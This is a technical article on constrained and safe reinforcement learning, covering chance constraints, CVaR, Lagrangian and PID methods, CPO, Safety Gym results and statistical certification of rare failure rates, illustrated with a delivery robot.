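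| Measure | Isolated incidents | Bursts of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incident frequency | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Failure rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of 10 or more incidents in an episode | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Average number of incidents in the worst 10 percent of episodes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average number in the worst 0.01 percent | 1 | 100 |

Whether the bursts are worse depends on the harm. If each incident is a scratch on a table, the repairs cost the same either way, and expected frequency is the right measure. If 100 incidents in one episode mean the robot has driven through a crowd, most people would prefer the isolated collisions.

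A chance constraint limits a probability instead of an average:

P(N ≥ k) ≤ δ,

where N is the number of incidents in an episode. With k = 1 it limits the failure rate, and by that measure the policy with bursts is a hundred times safer than the other. After the first collision of an episode, such a constraint also gives the robot no reason to avoid a second. With k = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the constraint excludes the bursts, but it would allow nine collisions on every delivery. A designer would therefore have to keep a limit on the expected frequency as well.

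Chance constraints also make the problem harder to solve. Whether an episode reaches k incidents is not a sum of per-step costs, so the agent's state may need to include the number of incidents so far. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates how to change the policy directly from the outcomes of whole episodes. Its policies were trained in simulation and ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone. The practical version of the method does not meet all the assumptions behind its guarantees.

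Those guarantees require many episodes. For a yes-or-no outcome, 2 ln(4/p)/ε² episodes per update are enough to keep the error in the estimated probability below ε, apart from any bias, where p is the accepted chance of failure per update. With ε = 0.005 and a total failure chance of 5 percent over 1,000 updates, this comes to about 900,000 episodes per update, and estimating how to improve the policy can require more. The formula does not depend on how rare incidents are, so fewer may be enough in practice. The required number also increases with the square of the largest possible total cost, so when one episode can contain many incidents, the failure rate is easier to estimate than the expected frequency. For example, the policy with bursts has a 90 percent chance of causing no incidents in 1,000 test episodes, and estimating its average as precisely as the other policy's takes about 100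 times as many episodes. The probability of ten or more incidents is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on the same rare episodes.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR_α) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it through the value at risk, a threshold that the cost exceeds only with a small probability. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) develops learning algorithms for limits on CVaR and for chance constraints. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below a limit of 25, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes is 100.

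For rare incidents, CVaR adds less than it seems to. If the failure rate is no higher than α, the worst fraction α contains every episode with an incident, and

CVaR_α = J_c / α.

A limit on CVaR is then only a stricter limit on the expected frequency, which is why CVaR over the worst 10 percent of episodes is the same for both policies in the table. The two policies differ in CVaR only if α is smaller than the failure rate of the policy with isolated incidents, and few episodes are then left to estimate CVaR from. Tetteh and Fleming average the ten worst of 100 test episodes. With α = 0.0001, the worst fraction of 10,000 episodes is a single episode.

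Limiting the cost of the worst episodes can also remove most of the reward. In Tetteh and Fleming's three navigation tasks, costs are common, and the worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On the easiest task, they then tried four families of stricter methods, some of which penalised predicted costs in the worst cases. They compared 17 policies, including one trained without constraints, and none brought the average cost of the worst tenth within the limit. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

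Results were better in simulated walking and running. On the two tasks with the worst initial results, several methods met the limit and kept a high reward, including ordinary Lagrangian methods with a lower limit on average cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is because policies could often produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding in walking and running, but rarely in navigation. If they are right, replacing the average with CVaR helps little where such episodes are rare, and lowering the limit on average cost may be enough where they are common.

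### Late incidents and limits on single steps

Discounting gives late incidents little weight, which matters most in long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, an incident at step 500 counts as only 0.0066 of an incident, so a policy that hits someone at that step in every episode would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.01. Counting incidents without a discount solves this problem for tasks that end.

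A step-wise limit solves it too, by requiring

E[c(s_h, a_h)] ≤ ξ_h for every step h.

Under a step-wise limit ξ_h, an incident that is certain to happen at any step breaks the limit whenever ξ_h is below 1. But the agent cannot save its allowance for the steps where it needs more. A limit of 0.005 expected collisions, spread evenly over a delivery of 240 one-second steps, allows a collision probability of about 1 in 48,000 at each step. Suppose the robot has to pass a crowded lift for ten seconds, with a collision probability of 0.0004 per second, and runs no risk elsewhere. Its expected number of collisions is 0.004, which is within the overall limit, but its risk at each step beside the lift is about 19 times the step-wise limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) softens this by adjusting the threshold to the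 remaining allowance and time. If the record shows only whether an incident occurred at each step, such a threshold has to apply to a predicted probability of an incident, which the agent must learn.

Averaging over all the states the robot might be in at a given step still lets low costs in some states offset high costs in others. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) instead apply the limit to the average cost of each action in its state, and they add up every excess without subtracting for steps that stay below the limit. Their algorithm starts without a known safe policy and violates the limit while it learns. They prove that the total excess grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors and a fixed term, so the average excess per episode shrinks. They also note that an action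 is hard to rule out when its cost is only slightly too high, or when it only rarely leads to a state with no safe way to continue.

Step-wise limits require a separate estimate of collision frequency for each step, which is harder than estimating a single total because the same incidents are divided among many estimates. At the permitted frequency, 1,000 deliveries lead to about five collisions. With five collisions, at least 235 of the 240 steps have no recorded collision. Dividing the data further by state and action leaves even less for each estimate.

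*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a limit on the highest cost at any step of an episode, which it describes as difficult to evaluate and possibly pessimistic. If every incident costs 1, the expected highest cost is the failure rate, so this limit adds nothing new. If the cost measures the force of a collision, the highest cost distinguishes one violent impact from many light touches with the same total cost.

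### Who bears the risk

The expected incident frequency is also an average over starting states. Suppose 2 percent of the robot's deliveries go to one wing of the building, where it collides on one trip in four, and it never collides anywhere else. The average is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, which equals the permitted frequency, but the people in that wing bear all of the risk. Chance constraints and CVaR also allow this if they apply to all deliveries together.

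The designer can address this problem with the same kind of constraint, by defining a separate cost for each wing and limiting the expected frequency among deliveries to that wing. The policy may then collect less reward, since the robot can no longer offset a dangerous destination with safe ones. Each estimate also uses less data, because 1,000 deliveries spread evenly over 50 destinations provide only about 20 for each. Twenty deliveries are enough to expose a collision rate of one in four, since the chance of seeing no collisions at that rate is only 0.3 percent. They cannot confirm a rate of one in 200, at which the chance of seeing no collisions is 90 percent. Even with separate limits, individuals face different risks, because someone whose desk is beside the mail room is near every delivery.

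### When one incident is too many

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Mars rover, which a single violation may destroy. A limit that holds only on average is of little use to the rover's engineers. An almost-sure constraint instead requires the cost to stay below a limit with probability 1. The limit can apply either to the total cost of an episode or to the cost of each step.

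*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of limit in a small problem. The agent can repeat an action that earns 1 point and causes 1 unit of damage, or stop. If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy repeats the action five times and stops. If only the expected damage must not exceed 5, one optimal policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn 5 points on average, but the random one causes more than 5 units of damage in a third of episodes, and 20 or more in about one episode in 38. The expected limit also permits the five-repetition policy but gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

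Stopping after exactly five repetitions requires the agent to keep count. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds the remaining allowance to the state and makes the reward minus infinity once the agent has exceeded its allowance. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit rules out every episode that does so, while a large enough finite penalty keeps the expected cost within the limit. Penalties therefore differ less from constraints when they apply to exceeding the allowance instead of to each incident. Tetteh and Fleming included finite penalties of this kind among their stricter methods for navigation, and these penalties failed like the other methods.

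A more basic problem is that an almost-sure constraint may leave the agent nothing to do. Even the slow route in the two-route example has a collision probability of 0.001, so a robot that must never collide has to stay in the mail room. Wachi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the cost as an unknown but deterministic function of state and action. They also assume that the best policy stays below the limit by some margin, and that the agent can estimate the cost of untried actions within a known margin of error. If the agent finds no action that is safe enough, it can make an emergency stop, which returns it to the start from any state. Wendl and colleagues call the emergency-stop assumption restrictive, since it amounts to being able to stop time. A helicopter in mid-air cannot stop and wait for someone to fetch it, the way a delivery robot usually can.

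In practice, Wachi and colleagues guarantee safety with high probability instead of certainty. Other papers use "with high probability" for a weaker guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during learning meets the limit on expected cost. This probability is over runs of the learning process, and individual episodes may still exceed the limit even when every policy meets it. A designer who reads "safe with 99 percent probability" needs to know whether it means that 99 percent of deliveries will be collision-free, or that there is a 99 percent chance that no policy will exceed the permitted collision rate.

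Of all these requirements, an almost-sure constraint is the hardest to verify from experience. No number of episodes without an incident can prove that a policy never causes one, because a small enough failure rate is compatible with all of them, though a single incident would disprove it. A proof has to rely on assumptions about the environment, such as a limit on how much the cost can change between similar actions.

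## How learning algorithms enforce the limit from estimated costs

A learning algorithm can estimate whether a policy keeps to a limit on the expected incident frequency by averaging the number of incidents in recent episodes. It corrects the policy when that average is too high. Most constrained learning algorithms repeat this cycle hundreds of times or more, and they differ mainly in how they use the average to change the policy.

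### The Lagrangian loop

A Lagrangian method searches for the multiplier λ, the price per incident, while the agent learns. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give a general procedure, which looks like this for the delivery robot:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of deliveries, recording rewards and collisions.
2. Calculate the average number of collisions per delivery, Ĵ_c, as an estimate of J_c.
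3. Replace λ with λ + K(Ĵ_c − d), or with zero if the result is negative. K is a step size that the designer chooses.
4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that increases J_r − λJ_c, and start again.

Suppose λ is 200, K is 100, d is 0.005 and a batch has 30 deliveries. If there is one collision, the average is 0.033 collisions per delivery, so λ rises by 2.8. If there are no collisions, λ falls by 0.5.

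Step 4 changes the policy, usually a neural network, so that actions with a better predicted score become more probable. The score comes from two learned functions, one that predicts future reward and a cost critic that predicts future incidents. Stooke and colleagues keep them separate because λ can change quickly, and a single function trained on reward minus λ times cost would soon be out of date. They also divide the score by 1 + λ because a large λ would otherwise make the policy updates too large.

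The loop can take a long time to reach the correct multiplier, which is about 210.5 in the two-route example. If λ starts at zero, the robot takes the fast route every time and has 0.02 collisions per delivery. λ then rises by an average of 1.5 per batch and takes about 140 batches, or 4,200 deliveries, to reach the correct value. The robot has about 84 collisions in that time, but the limit would allow only 21.

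Starting with a high multiplier avoids some of this harm. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried an initial multiplier of 1,000 on two simple simulated tasks. The agents met the constraint but could earn substantially less reward. A high initial multiplier may also fall too early. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot roughly satisfied the constraint until it learned to run, around the 350th update. Keeping it within the limit then required a larger multiplier, and the algorithm could not raise the multiplier fast enough.

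### Overshoot and PID control

Once the multiplier λ rises above 210.5 in the two-route example, the best response is to take the slow route every time. The multiplier then falls by an average of 0.4 per batch until it drops below 210.5, and the robot returns to the fast route. If the policy responded immediately, the robot would use the fast route in 4/19 of all batches, the same 21 percent as in the best mixed policy. The long-run average would therefore equal the limit, but in about one batch out of five the policy in use would be at four times the limit.

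Real policies change gradually, so the oscillations are slower. The multiplier λ adds up all past differences between the measured average cost and the limit d, so it keeps rising until the average falls back to d. By then λ is too high, and the policy becomes more cautious than necessary before λ comes down. Stooke and colleagues observed oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. They also point out that earlier convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

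Control engineers call a correction based on accumulated past errors integral control. They often add a proportional and a derivative term, and the combination is PID control. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

- Δ is the current excess, Ĵ_c − d.
- I is the running sum of these excesses, which the algorithm resets to zero whenever it would become negative.
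- ∂ is the increase in Ĵ_c since the previous batch, or zero if Ĵ_c has fallen.

The proportional term K_P Δ raises the penalty immediately when the average exceeds d and falls to zero when the average returns to d. The derivative term can raise the penalty before the average reaches d, if collisions are becoming more frequent. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the average is steady at d, and without a penalty the agent would drift back to the fast route.

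In simulations with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at limits from 50 to 200 incidents per episode. A larger K_I could also remove them, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and reduced the reward. The settings also depend on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the correct multiplier ten times as large. For one of their methods, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the multiplier at about 0.06 to 0.15 in navigation and at about 20 to 30 in walking and running, where rewards are far larger. Stooke and colleagues reduce this dependence by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part.

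*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of the controller's formula. The method reduced oscillation in simulation, and the paper leaves tests on real robots to future work.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method reacts after a policy has caused too many incidents. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead predicts the cost of a new policy before the agent uses it. Achiam and colleagues choose the new policy π to increase predicted reward subject to

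J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

where π_k is the current policy. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the number of additional future incidents expected if the agent takes action a in state s instead of following π_k. The average is over the states that π_k visits and the actions that π would choose there.

This prediction ignores that a new policy also visits different states. If the robot turns towards the kitchen more often, it will spend more time there, but the calculation still weights the kitchen by how often the old policy went there. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that such predictions match the true value and its gradient at the current policy. They become less reliable for policies further from it. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from those of π_k by at most δ on average.

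The algorithm approximates the problem with simpler functions, calculates the best step, and shortens that step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. It calculates the penalty multiplier from scratch for each batch. If it finds no acceptable step within the trust region, it takes a recovery step chosen only to reduce cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact update of this kind satisfies

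J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose for rare incidents. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which are common settings, the last term is 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.00001, the bound allows 0.019 incidents when d is 0.005, almost four times the limit. It also assumes that J_c(π_k) and the cost advantages are known exactly, whereas the algorithm has only estimates from a batch.

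To add a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues increase the cost by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. In their simulated tasks, such as running in a circle without leaving a safe area, CPO kept this increased cost close to the limit, while with a Lagrangian method the cost was often too high or too low during training. Without the margin, CPO still nearly satisfied the original constraint.

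### When most batches contain no incident

All these methods depend on the average from a recent batch. Suppose the delivery robot's policy is exactly at the limit of 0.005 collisions per delivery, with at most one collision per delivery. In batches of 30, with K = 100, the Lagrangian loop then behaves as follows:

| Collisions in the batch | Probability | Measured average | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
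| 0 | 86% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.033 | +2.8 |
| 2 or more | 1% | 0.067 or more | +6.2 or more |

The measured average is zero in most batches and at least 6.7 times the limit in the rest, so it is never close to the true value. The changes in λ cancel out in the long run, but a single batch shows very little about the policy. A policy that collides on one delivery in 50, four times the permitted rate, still has a 55 percent chance of completing a batch without a collision, and each such batch lowers λ.

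The designer can increase K to shorten the dangerous period at the start. With K = 1,000, the multiplier reaches 210.5 after about 14 batches and 8 collisions. But a single chance collision also raises it by 28, so a robot whose multiplier was 200 would avoid the fast route for the next few batches.

Rare incidents also make it hard to know which behaviour to change. A batch without collisions contains no direct evidence about which actions are risky, so the penalty depends on what the cost critic learned from earlier batches. When a collision does happen, many of the actions before it had nothing to do with it. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a related problem in simulated navigation, where the agent receives a cost only when it touches a hazard and most updates contain little information about near misses. In another of its tasks, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes temporarily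 violated the constraint again.

CPO has the same difficulty. After a batch with no collisions, the measured cost is zero and the whole allowance appears unused. If the cost critic also predicts almost no collisions, nearly any step in the trust region passes the check. After a batch with one collision, the measured cost is 0.033, and the algorithm may take a recovery step even if the policy's true cost was well within the limit.

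PID control can make the algorithm react more strongly to an isolated collision. When a batch with a collision follows a batch with none, the derivative term responds as if safety had suddenly deteriorated, and the proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier for one batch and then removes the increase. Stooke and colleagues smooth both terms over time because the estimates are noisy. For the delivery robot, an average with a typical error of one fifth of the limit requires about 5,000 deliveries, or 167 batches, and the policy would change many times during that period.

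### The Safety Gym study

The best-known comparison of these algorithms avoids this problem because its incidents are very common. In 2019, Ray and colleagues set d to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so the agent may have a cost at one step in 40. A batch of 30 episodes at the limit contains 750 such steps. By contrast, a driver who spends an hour a day at the wheel and has one collision in ten years has one in about 13 million steps, counting one step per second. The delivery robot's limit of one in 48,000 steps is 1,200 times stricter than the one in Safety Gym.

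Many of the incidents are steps that the agent spends inside a hazard, which in Safety Gym is a circle on the floor with no physical effect. Each step inside adds a new cost, so 25 steps in one circle are enough to reach the limit. Later work has kept similar limits. *SGPC* (2026) uses a default limit of 25 and tighter limits of 15 and 5. Even a limit of 5 permits a cost at one step in 200 if an episode has 1,000 steps.

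The study covered 18 environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities. The robots were a simple point-like machine, a car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. The tasks were to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, and the layout changed in every episode. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm with three random seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with the two simpler robots and 100 million with Doggo.

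They divided each result by that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, so PPO scores 1 on each measure. TRPO also ignores costs. Return is the final policy's reward, and violation is how far its average cost exceeds the limit. The cost rate is again the average cost over all of training, here measured per step.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
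| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated violations by the end of training, but their cost rates were still about a quarter of PPO's, partly because the cost rate also counts permitted incidents. The methods did badly with Doggo, which is not apparent from the averages. PPO-Lagrangian's return there was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054. CPO's violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of an algorithm that ignored safety.

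Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that their environments were harder than those in the original CPO paper. They also left out the learned predictor that had given CPO its safety margin in that paper, which may explain part of the difference in results. They tuned each algorithm by hand and warn that their settings may not produce its best performance.

Later evidence gives more reason for caution about the exact scores. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much final scores varied between training runs in *CRAX*, a faster set of simulated tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval was about ±40 percent of the mean with three seeds and ±22 percent with five. They also found that changing one ordinary PPO setting more than doubled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on a box-pushing task. The large differences in violation between CPO and the Lagrangian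 methods are therefore more convincing than the smaller differences in reward between the two Lagrangian methods.

### Measuring harm during training

Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate because a lower rate means fewer unsafe interactions per step. It also allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. In Safety Gym, the average training episode met the limit if the cost rate was at most 25/1,000, or 0.025.

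A run with large oscillations can have the same cost rate as a steady one. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a policy that alternates between 0 and 50 incidents per episode has a cost rate of 0.025 per step, the same as a policy that always causes 25.

Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the amounts by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The average excess is 12.5 per episode for the alternating policy and zero for the steady one. When incidents are rare, however, chance alone produces an apparent excess. If the delivery robot's policy is exactly at the limit of 0.005, batches of 30 deliveries show an average excess of 0.0043, because batches without a collision do not offset those with one.

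Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure of how long unsafe behaviour continues without interruption. For each training episode, they divide the longest run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch and average these values over a third of the training period. Some versions average only the worst batches.

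In one of the paper's tasks, an agent approaches the centre of a circular forbidden region. CPO and another algorithm, WCSAC, had the same cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC score was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC tended to stay in the forbidden region for much longer at a time. CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one. Because EMCC takes the highest value in each batch, this should have made CPO look worse, so the comparison is convincing. The same difference in batch size makes other comparisons in the paper harder to interpret, including those in which TRPO-Lagrangian scores worse than an algorithm with one episode per batch.

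A low EMCC can also be misleading. On three versions of the task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took a short route straight through the forbidden region. Its final policies had an average cost of about 9, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the average cost, which reveals such cases. For collisions that last one step, EMCC adds almost no information, since the longest run is nearly always one or zero.

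### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

In Tomilin and colleagues' 2026 comparison, PPO-Lagrangian's final policies met a limit of 25 on 96 percent of 24 tasks. The PID version met it on 79 percent, with slightly higher reward. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward among safe policies on only two tasks, so its good safety record again came with lower reward. These figures describe only the final policies, after 500 million training steps.

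OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for an open-source software library, reports similarly mixed results for PID control. On all eight navigation tasks with a limit of 25, the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had a smaller standard deviation in final cost than the ordinary version. On one task, for example, the costs were 25.7 ± 7.8 with PID control and 25.8 ± 35.0 without it. But the PID version also earned less reward on all eight tasks and met the limit on only two, compared with three for the ordinary version. PID control seems to make costs more consistent, but they can still exceed the limit. CPO exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks and met it on all six walking, running and swimming tasks.

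In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that existing methods often exceed the limit significantly during training, and they attribute much of this to cost critics that predict too few incidents. Their method adds a cost when the agent approaches states similar to unsafe ones it has visited before. Over six seeds, it kept the average cost within the limit of 25 throughout training on four simulated movement tasks, while PID control exceeded the limit on at least one of them.

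Gao and colleagues compared the predictions of the cost critics in CPO and the PID method with average costs over 1,000 episodes. At a limit of 25 incidents per episode, that sample contains about 25,000 incidents, enough to reveal even a moderate error, but at the delivery robot's limit it would contain only about five.

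## Estimating a failure rate from few or no failures

At the delivery robot's limit of 0.005 collisions per delivery, 1,000 deliveries lead to about five collisions, and a cautious policy may have none. The meaning of such a record is easiest to work out for a policy that does not change, in episodes that do not affect one another. Each delivery then has the same probability p of a collision, which is both the failure rate and the expected incident frequency, since the robot has at most one collision per delivery. The number of collisions k in n deliveries follows the binomial distribution:

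P(k collisions) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

### No failures

The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a record the observed rate is zero, but p may well be higher. The designer can ask how high it could be before a clean record would be surprising. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

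The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean deliveries, for example, the bound is about 0.01. For a bound of 0.005, the rule gives 600 clean deliveries and the exact formula gives 598.

The 95 percent confidence level describes the test, not any one policy. A policy whose collision rate is at or above the limit passes the test at most 5 percent of the time. If a designer tests 100 policies that are all just above the limit, about five will pass and be wrongly certified.

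Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give a common rule of thumb that requires fewer episodes, stating that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. This minimum is correct, but 1/ε episodes without a failure give only 63 percent confidence, because (1 − ε)^(1/ε) is close to 1/e, or 0.37. A policy exactly at the robot's limit has a 37 percent chance of completing 200 deliveries without a collision. In their example, a car maker that needs a crash probability below one in 100 million per mile has to drive at least 100 million miles. For 95 percent confidence, it would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash. The paper's appendix mistakenly puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p trials above 50 percent, but the formula beside it gives 13.5 percent.

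Even in simulation, observing a rare failure can take a lot of testing. One agent studied by Uesato and colleagues, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training for fewer than 300,000. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 test episodes, more than the agent was trained for. When they used ordinary random testing to compare 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, 36 had not fallen by the end of the test, so it could not rank those 36.

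### A few failures

For k failures, the exact upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5 percent. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean record. A designer can use it to plan a test that tolerates some collisions. Each row of the table is a separate test whose length the designer fixes in advance, and each certifies a rate below 0.005 with 95 percent confidence.

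| Collisions allowed | Deliveries | Chance that the slow route passes | Average collisions if the robot takes the fast route throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% | 12 |
| 1 | 947 | 76% | 19 |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% | 25 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 98% | 42 |

The slow route has a collision probability of 0.001, a fifth of the limit, yet it fails the shortest test almost half the time. Longer tests would pass it more often but do more harm if the policy is dangerous. On the fast route, where the collision probability is 0.02, the designer could stop at the first collision, which comes after 50 deliveries on average. That would limit the damage, but one early collision is weak evidence that a policy exceeds the limit, since a policy exactly at the limit has a 22 percent chance of a collision within 50 deliveries.

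*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to test policies that a buyer receives from a vendor and can examine only by running them. It rejects the more familiar normal interval, which is unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. With no failures, that interval has zero width. After one collision in 598 deliveries, its upper bound is 0.0044, so the policy would pass, although the exact bound is 0.0079. At this sample size, a test based on the normal interval would have a 20 percent chance, instead of 5 percent, of passing a policy whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit.

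They also count an episode as a failure if the agent doesn't complete its task. Otherwise a policy could avoid failures by ending every episode immediately, just as a robot could by never leaving the mail room. Certifying a failure rate below 5 percent at 90 percent confidence takes only 45 episodes without a failure, but that limit is ten times the delivery robot's.

The bound is exact only if the episodes are independent. GS and colleagues ensure this by resetting their simulator before every episode and drawing a new starting state and random disturbances. A real building can't be reset this way. Suppose one day in ten is a conference day, when the robot collides on 5 percent of its deliveries, and it never collides on other days. Its average collision rate is 0.005. If the designer runs all 598 deliveries on one randomly chosen day, the policy has a 90 percent chance of passing, because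 the test samples only one day's conditions.

### Precision costs incidents

Showing that a rate is below a limit is easier than measuring it. The observed rate k/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how far it typically is from p. As a fraction of p itself, this is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np),

and np is the expected number of failures. The relative error is therefore about 1/√k, and an error of 10 percent takes about 100 incidents however rare they are. A lower failure rate increases the time needed to collect them but not the number of people the robot hits.

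| | Slow route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Deliveries for a 10 percent error | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Collisions | 100 | 100 |
| Time at four minutes a delivery, without breaks | 278 days | 14 days |

Ten percent is only the typical error, so the designer should still allow for an error of 20 percent. Rougher estimates need far fewer episodes. Ordinary testing needed about 510,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95 percent of the time. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, that many episodes would produce between four and five falls on average.

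### Why a policy needs a margin

The best policy for the two routes takes the fast one on 4/19 of deliveries, so its collision rate is exactly 0.005, which is the limit. However long the test, this policy has only a 5 percent chance of being certified as below the limit. The designer therefore has to aim for a lower rate, and the closer that rate is to the limit, the longer the test must be.

| Collision rate | Share of deliveries on the fast route | Reward per delivery | Test deliveries for at least an 80 percent chance of passing |
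|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 21% | 6.84 | no number is enough |
| 0.004 | 16% | 6.63 | about 29,000 |
| 0.0025 | 8% | 6.32 | about 3,900 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 6.00 | 1,258 |

Aiming for 0.004 loses only 0.21 points per delivery, but the test then causes about 115 collisions. Aiming for 0.0025 loses 0.53 points, and the test causes about ten. A designer who will use the policy for millions of deliveries may prefer 0.004 despite the longer test, but the larger margin of 0.0025 makes more sense if the robot will soon have a new policy.

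### Extending a test after a failure

Suppose the designer plans 598 deliveries, sees one collision, and decides to continue to 947, the length of the test that allows one. This looks harmless, because each test on its own wrongly passes a policy at the limit only 5 percent of the time. But the policy now has two chances. It completes the first 598 deliveries without a collision with probability 0.050. With probability 0.150 it has exactly one collision, and it then has a 0.174 chance of completing the other 349 without a second. The total is

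0.050 + 0.150 × 0.174 = 0.076,

so the chance of a false pass has risen from 5 to 7.6 percent. If the designer is also willing to extend the test after a second and a third collision, it reaches about 11 percent. With no limit on extensions, a policy exactly at the limit will eventually pass with certainty, because chance fluctuations in the observed rate will at some point take the bound below 0.005.

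One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the planned checks. If the first check gets 2.5 percent, the designer needs 736 deliveries without a failure instead of 598. The designer must then decide in advance when to check. Bounds that are valid at every stopping time let the designer check after every delivery and stop for any reason, while keeping the overall chance of error below 5 percent.

Such a test can use a running score that starts at 1. Each clean delivery multiplies the score by 0.999/0.995, and each collision multiplies it by 0.001/0.005, or one fifth. These factors compare how probable the result is at a rate of 0.001 and at the limit of 0.005. If the true rate is 0.005, the expected factor is

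0.995 × (0.999/0.995) + 0.005 × (0.001/0.005) = 1,

and if the rate is higher, the expected factor is below 1. A score that is never negative and does not increase on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The designer can therefore certify the policy as soon as the score reaches 20. Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s.

To pass, the robot needs 747 clean deliveries, plus about 400 more for each collision. With no collisions, that is 149 more than the 598 the fixed test requires, because this test lets the designer stop at any time. The slow route will eventually pass, after about 1,250 deliveries on average, whereas it fails the fixed test almost half the time. The designer can also keep a separate score for every possible limit. The lowest limit whose score has reached 20 is an upper confidence bound that remains valid whenever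 testing stops.

### Starting from a prior belief

None of these tests gives the probability that a particular policy is safe. A Bayesian estimate does, but it requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before testing. The usual choice is a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. After k failures in n episodes, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean

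(a + k)/(a + b + n).

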